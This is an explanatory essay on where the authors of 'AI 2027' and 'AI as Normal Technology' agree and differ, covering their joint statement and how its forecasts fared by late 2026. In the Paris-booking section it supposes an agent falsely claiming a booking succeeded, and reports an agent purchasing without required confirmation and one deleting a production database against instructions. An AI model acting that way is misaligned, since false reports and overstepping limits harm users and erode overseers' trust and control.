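# What the authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree on, and where they still differ

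## The two groups and their joint statement

In April 2025, two groups published opposed accounts of where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading, within two weeks of each other. "AI 2027" described AI overtaking people at every task within a few years and changing the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. "AI as Normal Technology" forecast something closer to electricity or the internet, with very large effects that arrive gradually over decades. Both texts found many more readers than their authors had expected, and readers came to treat them as the two ends of the debate. On 12 November 2025, five of the seven authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists eleven points on which they all agree, about half of them forecasts and half about policy.

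### What each group expects

The first account came from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's forecast as a story in dated episodes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, used to work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in forecasting competitions; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the team's material in livelier prose.

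The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose managers want each new model to be good above all at AI research. In early 2026 OpenBrain reaches a "progress multiplier" of 1.5, which means that its staff make as much progress on algorithms in a week with AI help as they would in a week and a half without it. A later model triples the pace. Each model speeds up the research that produces the next, better one, a loop called recursive self-improvement. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything.

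The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to growing computing power. Faster research also reaches diminishing returns sooner. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, AI researchers with a multiplier of 100 would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days. None of this requires a sudden jump. The group made that point again later in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which used the face of Mount Everest as an example of something continuous but still dangerously steep.

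The story also follows alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. OpenBrain's staff write down the goals and rules that a model should follow and train the model on them, but they cannot look inside it to check that the training worked. The authors wrote two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". They also did not claim to know the date. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

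Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue from the history of technology in "AI as Normal Technology." The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay to accompany a symposium, and it appeared close in time to "AI 2027" by coincidence. By "normal" they mean that AI will reach society through the same slow stages as earlier technologies. A normal technology can still have major effects, and they count electricity as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people and firms adopt them, and then use spreads while workplaces, habits and laws change. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly forty years passed before electric power showed up in the productivity statistics, because the gains came only once factory owners had redesigned whole factories.

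In this vocabulary, deployment means making an AI capability available in a product, which a company can do for hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Diffusion is the spread of actual use through the economy, including the changes in work, organisations and rules that use requires, and it takes far longer. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gave the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which less than 1% of users used on any given day almost a year after OpenAI had added them.

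In the same piece, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their thesis. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, firms and regulators have many points at which they can shape the outcome, and the speed of technical progress matters less than it seems to. They extend this even to AI that improves itself, because they think most limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. The argument is somewhat loose, because they also say that deployment is now nearly instant, so the time they expect institutions to have must come mostly from slow diffusion. The thesis is also partly advice, since Narayanan and Kapoor want people to treat AI as a tool they can and should keep under control.

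### From public debate to a joint text

The two groups argued in public several times during 2025. Kapoor debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan debated Kokotajlo in June on Bankless' podcast *LIMITLESS* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor found live conversation more useful than the written exchange. Alexander had disputed six of their essay's theses in the AI Futures Project's written reply, and they felt that the reply mostly did not address their arguments.

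One of their examples is Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna had never pushed humans towards the best possible forecasting, so there was no reason to expect AI to stop improving near the human level. But Narayanan and Kapoor count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability, so the limits of the evolved brain are not relevant to their prediction.

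The statement grew out of a closed-door workshop on the automation of AI research, held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Larsen and Kapoor attended, as did Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for his work on the security of machine learning. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the participants spent two days looking for strongly held near-term disagreements and were surprised to find none. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) give the workshop's length as a day and a half in *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on the event.

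Toner and colleagues describe two clusters among the participants with strong views, and cite "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", both published in April 2025, as illustrations. One cluster expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off earlier. The search for disagreements between the two views found none about the next few years, but they differ about what comes later.

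Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft, drawing on conversations with the others at CSET, at an AI conference called the Curve and elsewhere. By September, Narayanan and Kapoor had announced that a joint statement was coming. The signatories rewrote Carlini's draft several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views, and the magazine *Asterisk* published it.

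The joint statement is signed by Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Carlini wrote the first draft but is not in the byline. Dean and Alexander, two of the five people who wrote "AI 2027", did not sign either. The signatories give no reason, but there is little reason to suspect a quarrel, since Alexander's earlier reply had praised the other side's willingness to cooperate. The agreement does not commit Dean, Alexander or anyone else who holds either view. Kapoor and Kokotajlo have since resumed the argument on the podcast Hard Fork.

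### The eleven points

| | Point of agreement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast |
| 2 | Strong AGI, if it came in the near future, would not be one | Forecast (conditional) |
| 3 | AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Forecast |
| 4 | AI may still often fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not come this decade | Forecast |
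| 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Forecast |
| 6 | Alignment remains unsolved | Judgment about risk |
| 7 | AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Policy |
| 8 | Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | Policy |
| 9 | Governments must build the capacity to follow AI development | Policy |
| 10 | The diffusion of AI through the economy is generally good | Judgment about risk |
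| 11 | A secret, rapid rise in AI capabilities would be bad, and governments should watch for it | Judgment about risk, with a policy attached |

The signatories divide the list into predictions (points 1 to 5) and policy (point 6 onward). Some of the policy points are not strictly proposals. Point 6 is mainly an assessment of the state of research, from which the signatories conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. In point 10, they weigh benefits against dangers and add that they do not want anyone "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

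How firmly the two groups commit themselves also varies a good deal. The "may" in point 4 is a much weaker commitment than the "must" in point 7. For every point except 8, 9 and 10, Kapoor and colleagues note, in the text or a footnote, where the two groups disagree. Those three points all concern policy, so the agreement is clearest on questions that don't require predictions.

### How much hangs on "strong AGI"

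People use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for very different things. The signatories refer to "strong AGI", which they describe as "humans in the cloud". They mean AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, operate on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything that humans do, just as well but faster and cheaper. A system that wrote superb code but could not learn an unfamiliar job as well as a talented new employee would not qualify.

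Point 1 describes the world below the bar, where people can probably switch to other tasks when AI becomes good enough to take over theirs. The signatories apply this to AI research. If AI automates one part of the research process, the remaining parts limit the pace, so research as a whole speeds up, but not dramatically. AI is mostly a tool that cannot work alone for long periods, and industries hand tasks over to it slowly, as they come to trust it and build the infrastructure and new ways of working that it needs. The claim about working alone is probably the easiest of these to check against events.

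Point 2 removes the mechanism, because a strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks, so displaced workers would have no tasks left where people did better. Narayanan and Kapoor, who rarely commit to dates, concede that if someone developed and deployed such a system within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all", and their framework would have failed or lost its use.

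It is also a fairly safe one from their point of view. The definition of strong AGI is so demanding that points 1 and 2 nearly follow from it, and the remaining dispute is whether any system will meet it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI of any kind depends on a system's environment as well as the system itself. They do not think a laboratory can produce it by making large language models (the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots) larger. They think it would take a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. If strong AGI arrived gradually in this way, their framework might still apply during the transition, though they think the endpoint is beyond what anyone can reasonably foresee or plan for. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen see current systems as early signs of strong AGI and think it will more likely than not arrive within a decade.

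In a footnote, those three also attach a reservation to point 1. They expect AI to stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if a long time passes between AI that matches top humans at most jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all. During that time, AI would still count as normal under point 1 as worded, but three of the five people who signed it might no longer agree.

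The meaning of "normal" has also shifted a little. Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor had written in AI as Normal Technology that they were urging people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Points 1 and 2 of the joint statement do sort technologies this way, with strong AGI as the dividing line. The other three signed a description of how AI will behave for a while, but not the advice that Narayanan and Kapoor attach to it.

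### Why the two views have no midpoint

The two groups' views of the short run overlap a lot, but Narayanan and Kapoor warned in September 2025 against looking for the truth halfway between them. They see each account as a worldview, with its own causal story about how technology changes society and with assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and predictions that support one another. Combining parts of the two could therefore produce a position that contradicts itself.

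Averaging the two forecasts might lead someone to expect AI to transform the economy in fifteen years, but it is hard to say what would produce that date. If self-improving AI can break through the barriers to diffusion, "AI 2027" implies that the change would come sooner. Otherwise, the precedent of electricity points to several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

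This argument works well against averaging dates but less well against mixed views in general, and the same piece contains a counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor separate their economic case, that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion, from their safety case, that people can control AI without first solving alignment. They acknowledge that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Toner and colleagues describe a different mixed view, in which companies fully automate AI research but still lack the data to make the resulting systems useful in other industries. Both positions combine claims from the two camps without contradiction, rather than averaging them.

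Narayanan and Kapoor called common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs, because even the relatively easy measures, which both sides can support, will be very hard to carry out. If those fail, Narayanan and Kapoor see little hope for the much more radical measures favoured by people who expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in every domain, to arrive soon.

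## What both groups expect by 2029, and how those expectations have held up

Some of the forecasts in points 3, 4 and 5 commit the signatories to much more than others. When Kapoor and colleagues call an outcome "possible", someone who gives it a 10% chance and someone who gives it 90% can both sign, and nothing that happens will prove either of them wrong. "Probably" commits them to more, since it means better than even odds. The headings also tend to be worded more strongly than the text under them.

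| Forecast | How firmly the signatories put it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI saturates most existing benchmarks | "We all believe" | The next few years |
| AI saturates every capability benchmark in three named reports | "Possible" | 2027 or 2028 |
| AI still regularly fails at tasks people find simple | "Probably" | Around 2029 |
| AI cannot reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | "None of us would be that surprised" | End of 2029 |
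| Strong AGI has not arrived | "Probably" | Start of 2029 |
| The world looks basically as it did in 2025 | "Probably" | Early 2029 |
| AI cannot independently discover new science | No hedge of its own | Early 2029 |
| AI is at least as transformative as the internet | "Will" in the heading, "could" in the text | No date |

### Benchmark scores

The signatories call a benchmark saturated when AI matches or beats expert humans on every task in it. All five expected most existing benchmarks, and the standard extensions of them, to be saturated within a few years. They were less confident about a broader claim, but thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate every capability benchmark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google referred to in their technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Some of these are exams, such as MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. Others require the model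 to carry out a piece of work, such as fixing reported bugs in real software (SWE-bench) or completing tasks through a command line (Terminal-Bench). Kapoor and colleagues extended the claim to all three versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out, and to a single system saturating all the benchmarks without being tuned for each one separately.

ARC-AGI-3 looked like the hardest item on that list, but scores on it have risen very fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, while people could solve every environment in it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model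 that presents the problem, manages its notes and passes on its moves. The lower score is from the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, so it is the one to compare with other models. The higher score is from a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed. By the lower score, ARC-AGI-3 was not saturated in September 2026. Still, a rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months makes the previous year's forecast of "possible by 2027 or 2028" look rather cautious.

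SWE-bench had different flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the edition that companies usually quoted, and argued that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI's staff had looked at 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. According to The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems (16% of the set), had faulty test cases that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in frontier models' training data, which raises scores. The signatories' definition of saturation mostly deals with the faulty tests, because it compares AI with experts under the same rules and the experts would fail those tests too, but it does not correct for memorised answers.

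The claim about "most" benchmarks therefore seems to be holding up. The claim about the full list remains open until the end of 2028, and a failure would count little against the five, because they agreed only that it could happen.

Both groups also knew that saturated benchmarks would not resolve much of their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't accurately measure the ability they are supposed to. A system could beat the best engineers on SWE-bench problems and still be unable to take over an engineer's job. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that scores overstate how useful AI systems are, but they think the gap is smaller, and they treat a few research-engineering benchmarks as evidence about when AI could automate AI research.

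People who expect AGI late can still expect fast progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress toward AGI. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts. But it sees views on how much benchmarks reveal about AGI as a crucial difference between Lifland and the people at the company Mechanize. Doubt about benchmarks also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor could sign point 3 while conceding little. In June 2026, after ARC-AGI and SWE-bench scores had already risen a long way, they published "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

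### Booking a flight to Paris

Point 4 covers tasks that nearly any adult can manage. The signatories give the example of asking an AI to "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website made for people. They compare the AI with a travel agent, who may choose a flight that leaves too early for the customer's taste but will not send the customer to London by mistake. Kapoor and colleagues think an AI system in 2029 may sometimes fail much worse than that. It might get lost in the website's menus for no clear reason, never book anything, and then lie that it had completed the booking. They see the same risk in shopping online, filing taxes and scheduling meetings.

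The main cause they give is the long tail of errors. Each odd situation is rare (a pop-up in the wrong place, an airport with two names, a card payment that needs a second confirmation), but there are very many of them, and a longer task has more chances to hit one. If a booking takes 20 steps and a system has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it will complete about 82% of bookings. That may be good enough for someone who checks the result before paying, but it is terrible for someone who wants to hand over a credit card and forget about it.

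The signatories similarly expect AI to be useful where a person can reasonably check the work, and think it may still be unusable in 2029 where people need high assurance. They expect models that reason step by step before answering to reduce these confusions but not eliminate them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think developers will plausibly fix the problem within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

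Among current benchmarks, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) comes fairly close to the Paris example. It tests how well agents can use a computer through its graphical interface. Earlier tests of this kind, including the first OSWorld, mostly had short, narrow tasks. The new one has 108 professional workflows, which may span several applications, and the median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours.

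Researchers can score such a task in two ways. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, binary accuracy counts a task only if the final score is perfect, while partial accuracy averages the credit for the parts the agent completed. An agent that did nine tenths of every workflow but finished none would have 90% partial accuracy and zero binary accuracy. Partial accuracy is a fair measure of progress in the technology, but it is the wrong measure for the Paris question because an unfinished flight booking is no use to the traveller.

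Even a perfect binary score would leave some doubt about how well agents handle everyday tasks in the real world. OSWorld 2.0 uses mocked-up websites, and a simulated user supplies any permission or information a task requires from the user. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* experiments, the same language model acted as the agent and the simulated user, and did part of the scoring. The agent could also type commands directly into the machine, which makes many tasks easier but isn't possible for a traveller using an airline's website. The signatories had expected high scores on benchmark versions of everyday tasks, but had doubts about performance outside benchmarks.

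The most direct study of the reliability problem comes from the "AI as Normal Technology" side of the debate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026), which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, borrows ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. The paper first circulated in February 2026, and a later revision for a conference added newer models and corrected the calculation of consistency. The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team tested them as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates a customer service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

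Every agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The team then rephrased the instructions in five ways, made the tools fail 20% of the time, changed the data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their own work. To measure consistency of outcome, they took *p*, the share of runs in which an agent succeeded at a task, calculated (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the results over the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task five times out of five gets 1. Four out of five gives only 0.36, and three out of five gives 0.04. The measure is deliberately separate from accuracy, so an agent that fails all five times also gets 1 for being predictable.

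Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, so an agent that can do a task often fails at it on the next attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when someone reworded the instructions.

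Newer models estimated their average chance of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, although charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. But on GAIA they had become no better, and in a few cases worse, at identifying which of their own answers were wrong. This matters to someone booking flights, who would only need to check the doubtful bookings if the agent reliably flagged them.

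The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and relies on another language model to judge rule-breaking. The newest models it tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which predate GPT-6 Astra. More fundamentally, a plateau in reliability cannot outlast a large enough rise in accuracy, because an agent that succeeded at everything would also be consistent. AI 2027 predicts roughly this outcome in the end. For now, though, the result supports the shared forecast, and failures outside the laboratory fit it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, once made a purchase without the user's required confirmation, and that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

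Consumers were also slow to let AI do their shopping. Observer (2026) reported that the AI browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity had struggled to find users, and that OpenAI's Instant Checkout had disappointed in a pilot with Walmart. This may be changing, as Zvi Mowshowitz described purchases by AI agents as rising rapidly in *AI #196*, one of his weekly surveys of AI news, in late November 2026. About a week later, in *AI #197*, he judged OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra to be smarter than its predecessor but in many ways less useful. That is one heavy user's impression, but it is the kind of result to expect if point 4 is right. The forecast that AI would still regularly fail at simple tasks holds for now, with three years left to run on the Paris example.

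### Working alone for long periods

Point 1's claim about working alone doesn't put a number on "long", but METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures something close to it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of about three and a half hours. That figure predates a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (two working days) or more.

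The 16 hours refer to how long the tasks would take a person, and the AI may need far less time. The model also fails tasks of that length half the time. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. The AI Futures Project, which had built its forecasting model on these time horizons, has grown wary of them too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

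Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is a harsher critic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that test designers favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, and that real work is much messier. He relies on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with an 80% success rate in the company's own work grew far more slowly than "AI 2027" or an extrapolation of METR's chart would imply. Naam admits that he has little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be the most important company here.

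The claim in point 1, that AI is a tool that cannot work alone for long, is harder to defend when AI completes half of a set of two-day jobs. But a manager would still supervise an employee who failed at half of their jobs, and Naam's figures suggest that AI does worse on real work.

### Discovering new science

The shared forecast that looks least likely to hold is that AI will not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and implies a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out, was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

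Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Such a check could fail if the software accepted a bad step, or if the code proved a slightly different, easier statement than the intended one. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib ran several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof within a day. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the statement matched the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

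The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every wider class of function. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, more because of its rules than any doubt about the proof. A solution needs publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

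This may not count as *independent* discovery, because Alpöge has explained that he steered the research towards a promising approach. According to Mint, he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Read strictly, the forecast still holds. But if the signatories meant to predict how much of a discovery AI could make, it seems mostly wrong after only a year, at least for mathematics.

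There were other cases besides Alpöge's proof. In October OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without them could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

Mathematics suits AI because a machine can check the answer and nobody has to run an experiment. The evidence from laboratory science is less clear. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in The New York Times (2026). If the group is right, Claude was a useful assistant working on other people's findings, which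 is well within what the signatories expected.

### When strong AGI might arrive

All five signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed easily, since they do not expect it any time soon. The AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely". Their medians, the years by which each thought strong AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, had moved later since the scenario came out.

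| | Median when "AI 2027" appeared (April 2025) | Median at the joint statement (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the shift to events since April and to improvements in the AI 2027 authors' forecasting model. Such medians can change by decades. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as roughly 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, and 2027 in December 2022.

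The group's later updates often give dates for other milestones, which are easy to mistake for AGI dates. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher is more advanced. A company would do better with it alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The milestone closest to strong AGI is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

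For most of 2026 the evidence was mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, the scenario would go from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power to delay this further. In July they revised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

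Then, in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of "AI 2027". They now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

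That is a year earlier than the date in point 4. If the two terms mean about the same thing, anyone at the upper end of the range can no longer believe that strong AGI probably won't come before 2029, and someone at the lower end could easily pass 50% if the forecast covered another year. So one of the firmer agreements in the statement probably no longer holds for one side, twelve months after publication, because some of the people who signed it changed their minds.

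It is less clear how much to rely on the new forecast. Lifland and colleagues wrote it quickly and warned that it might contain errors, although they doubted that these would change the main conclusions. Its biggest input is METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. But some revision was surely due, because less than three months earlier such an acceleration had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model.

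In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Larger panels expect AGI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2047, both assuming it comes this century. The institute surveyed them in the spring, so they had not seen METR's report.

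### As big as the internet

Point 5 is the least risky of the three. The signatories admit that it is hard to state precisely, and they set neither a date nor a measure. They compare AI with the way the internet changed shopping, banking, news and travel, and add that someone predicting the internet's effects in 1990 would have missed whole categories of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, leaving people to control the systems and decide what to use them for. AI 2027 treats "as big as the internet" as a stage the world will pass through quickly on the way to something bigger than any earlier technology.

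AI adoption is widespread in some places but shallow in most. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, citing a US Census Bureau survey question in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large companies are further along. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

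People do use AI when it is built into products they already use. Observer reports that about half of Walmart's app users have tried its built-in chatbot, and that those who use it place orders that are 35% larger. That may simply be because keen shoppers are more likely to try it. Programmers have adopted AI the most. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

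The signatories' other prediction for early 2029, that people will still do most of the work, looks safe so far. Unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.7% at the end of 2025, against 4.4% for the whole workforce, and Observer links this to AI's skill at entry-level tasks. Even if AI explains the entire gap, people are still doing most of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor can attribute the flat profit figure to the usual delay between buying a technology and reorganising around it. The figure is also weak evidence against AI 2027, because in that scenario the decisive changes happen inside an AI company, well before any effect shows up in most other firms' accounts.

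## Why their longer forecasts differ, and what evidence could decide

The longer forecasts differ mainly because the two groups disagree about whether AI that does AI research can keep speeding up its own progress, or whether the world outside the laboratory will limit the pace. They also disagree about whether AI has to learn from slow experience, how informative benchmark scores are, and how quickly people are adopting AI, all of which bear on the main dispute.

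### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Alexander called self-improvement the key disagreement. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which it could do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor think it cannot. He was surprised that their essay said so little about this. They answered in AI as Normal Technology that a system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own technical design.

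In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan uses the example of clinical trials. A new treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of people, and a drug that an AI designed in an afternoon would still have to go through them. Trials therefore limit how soon AI could cure a disease, but not how soon it could write better AI software, so Narayanan and Kapoor need other arguments for limits on AI research itself.

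"AI as Normal Technology" argues that conformity among researchers could slow AI progress. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and a single design, the transformer, has now dominated for most of a decade. The essay also cites a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Alexander quotes this passage and agrees that conformity could slow AI research, as it could slow anything, but he thinks the field is plainly moving very fast at the moment.

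The other is about bottlenecks. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it is sped up. If AI makes half of the work of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes just under twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the whole goes about nine times faster, and at 99% it goes about fifty times faster.

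So the argument depends on the claim that a sizeable part of the work will resist automation. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the bottlenecks could include computing power, data from real-world experiments, and others that nobody has noticed because something else is still holding progress back. As precedents, they note that few people saw the importance of good practice environments for training AI, or of power supplies for data centres, until companies needed them. The history is fair, but a claim about unidentified bottlenecks is hard to argue against. AI 2027 can answer that the share of work that resists automation shrinks as AI improves, and that for strong AGI it would be close to zero by definition.

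In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong and add that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved." Kapoor and colleagues repeat the footnote in the joint statement. In Seoul, Narayanan called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

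But Narayanan also narrowed what would count. He separated recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four implies any of the others. A company might claim self-improvement because a language model proposed many small changes to its own design and a computer kept the ones that worked. He dismisses that as "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning automated trial and error with settings. Under the strictest definition, AI would have to replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas go into AI systems. He thinks near-term self-improvement could greatly increase speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, but he doesn't expect the same for creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

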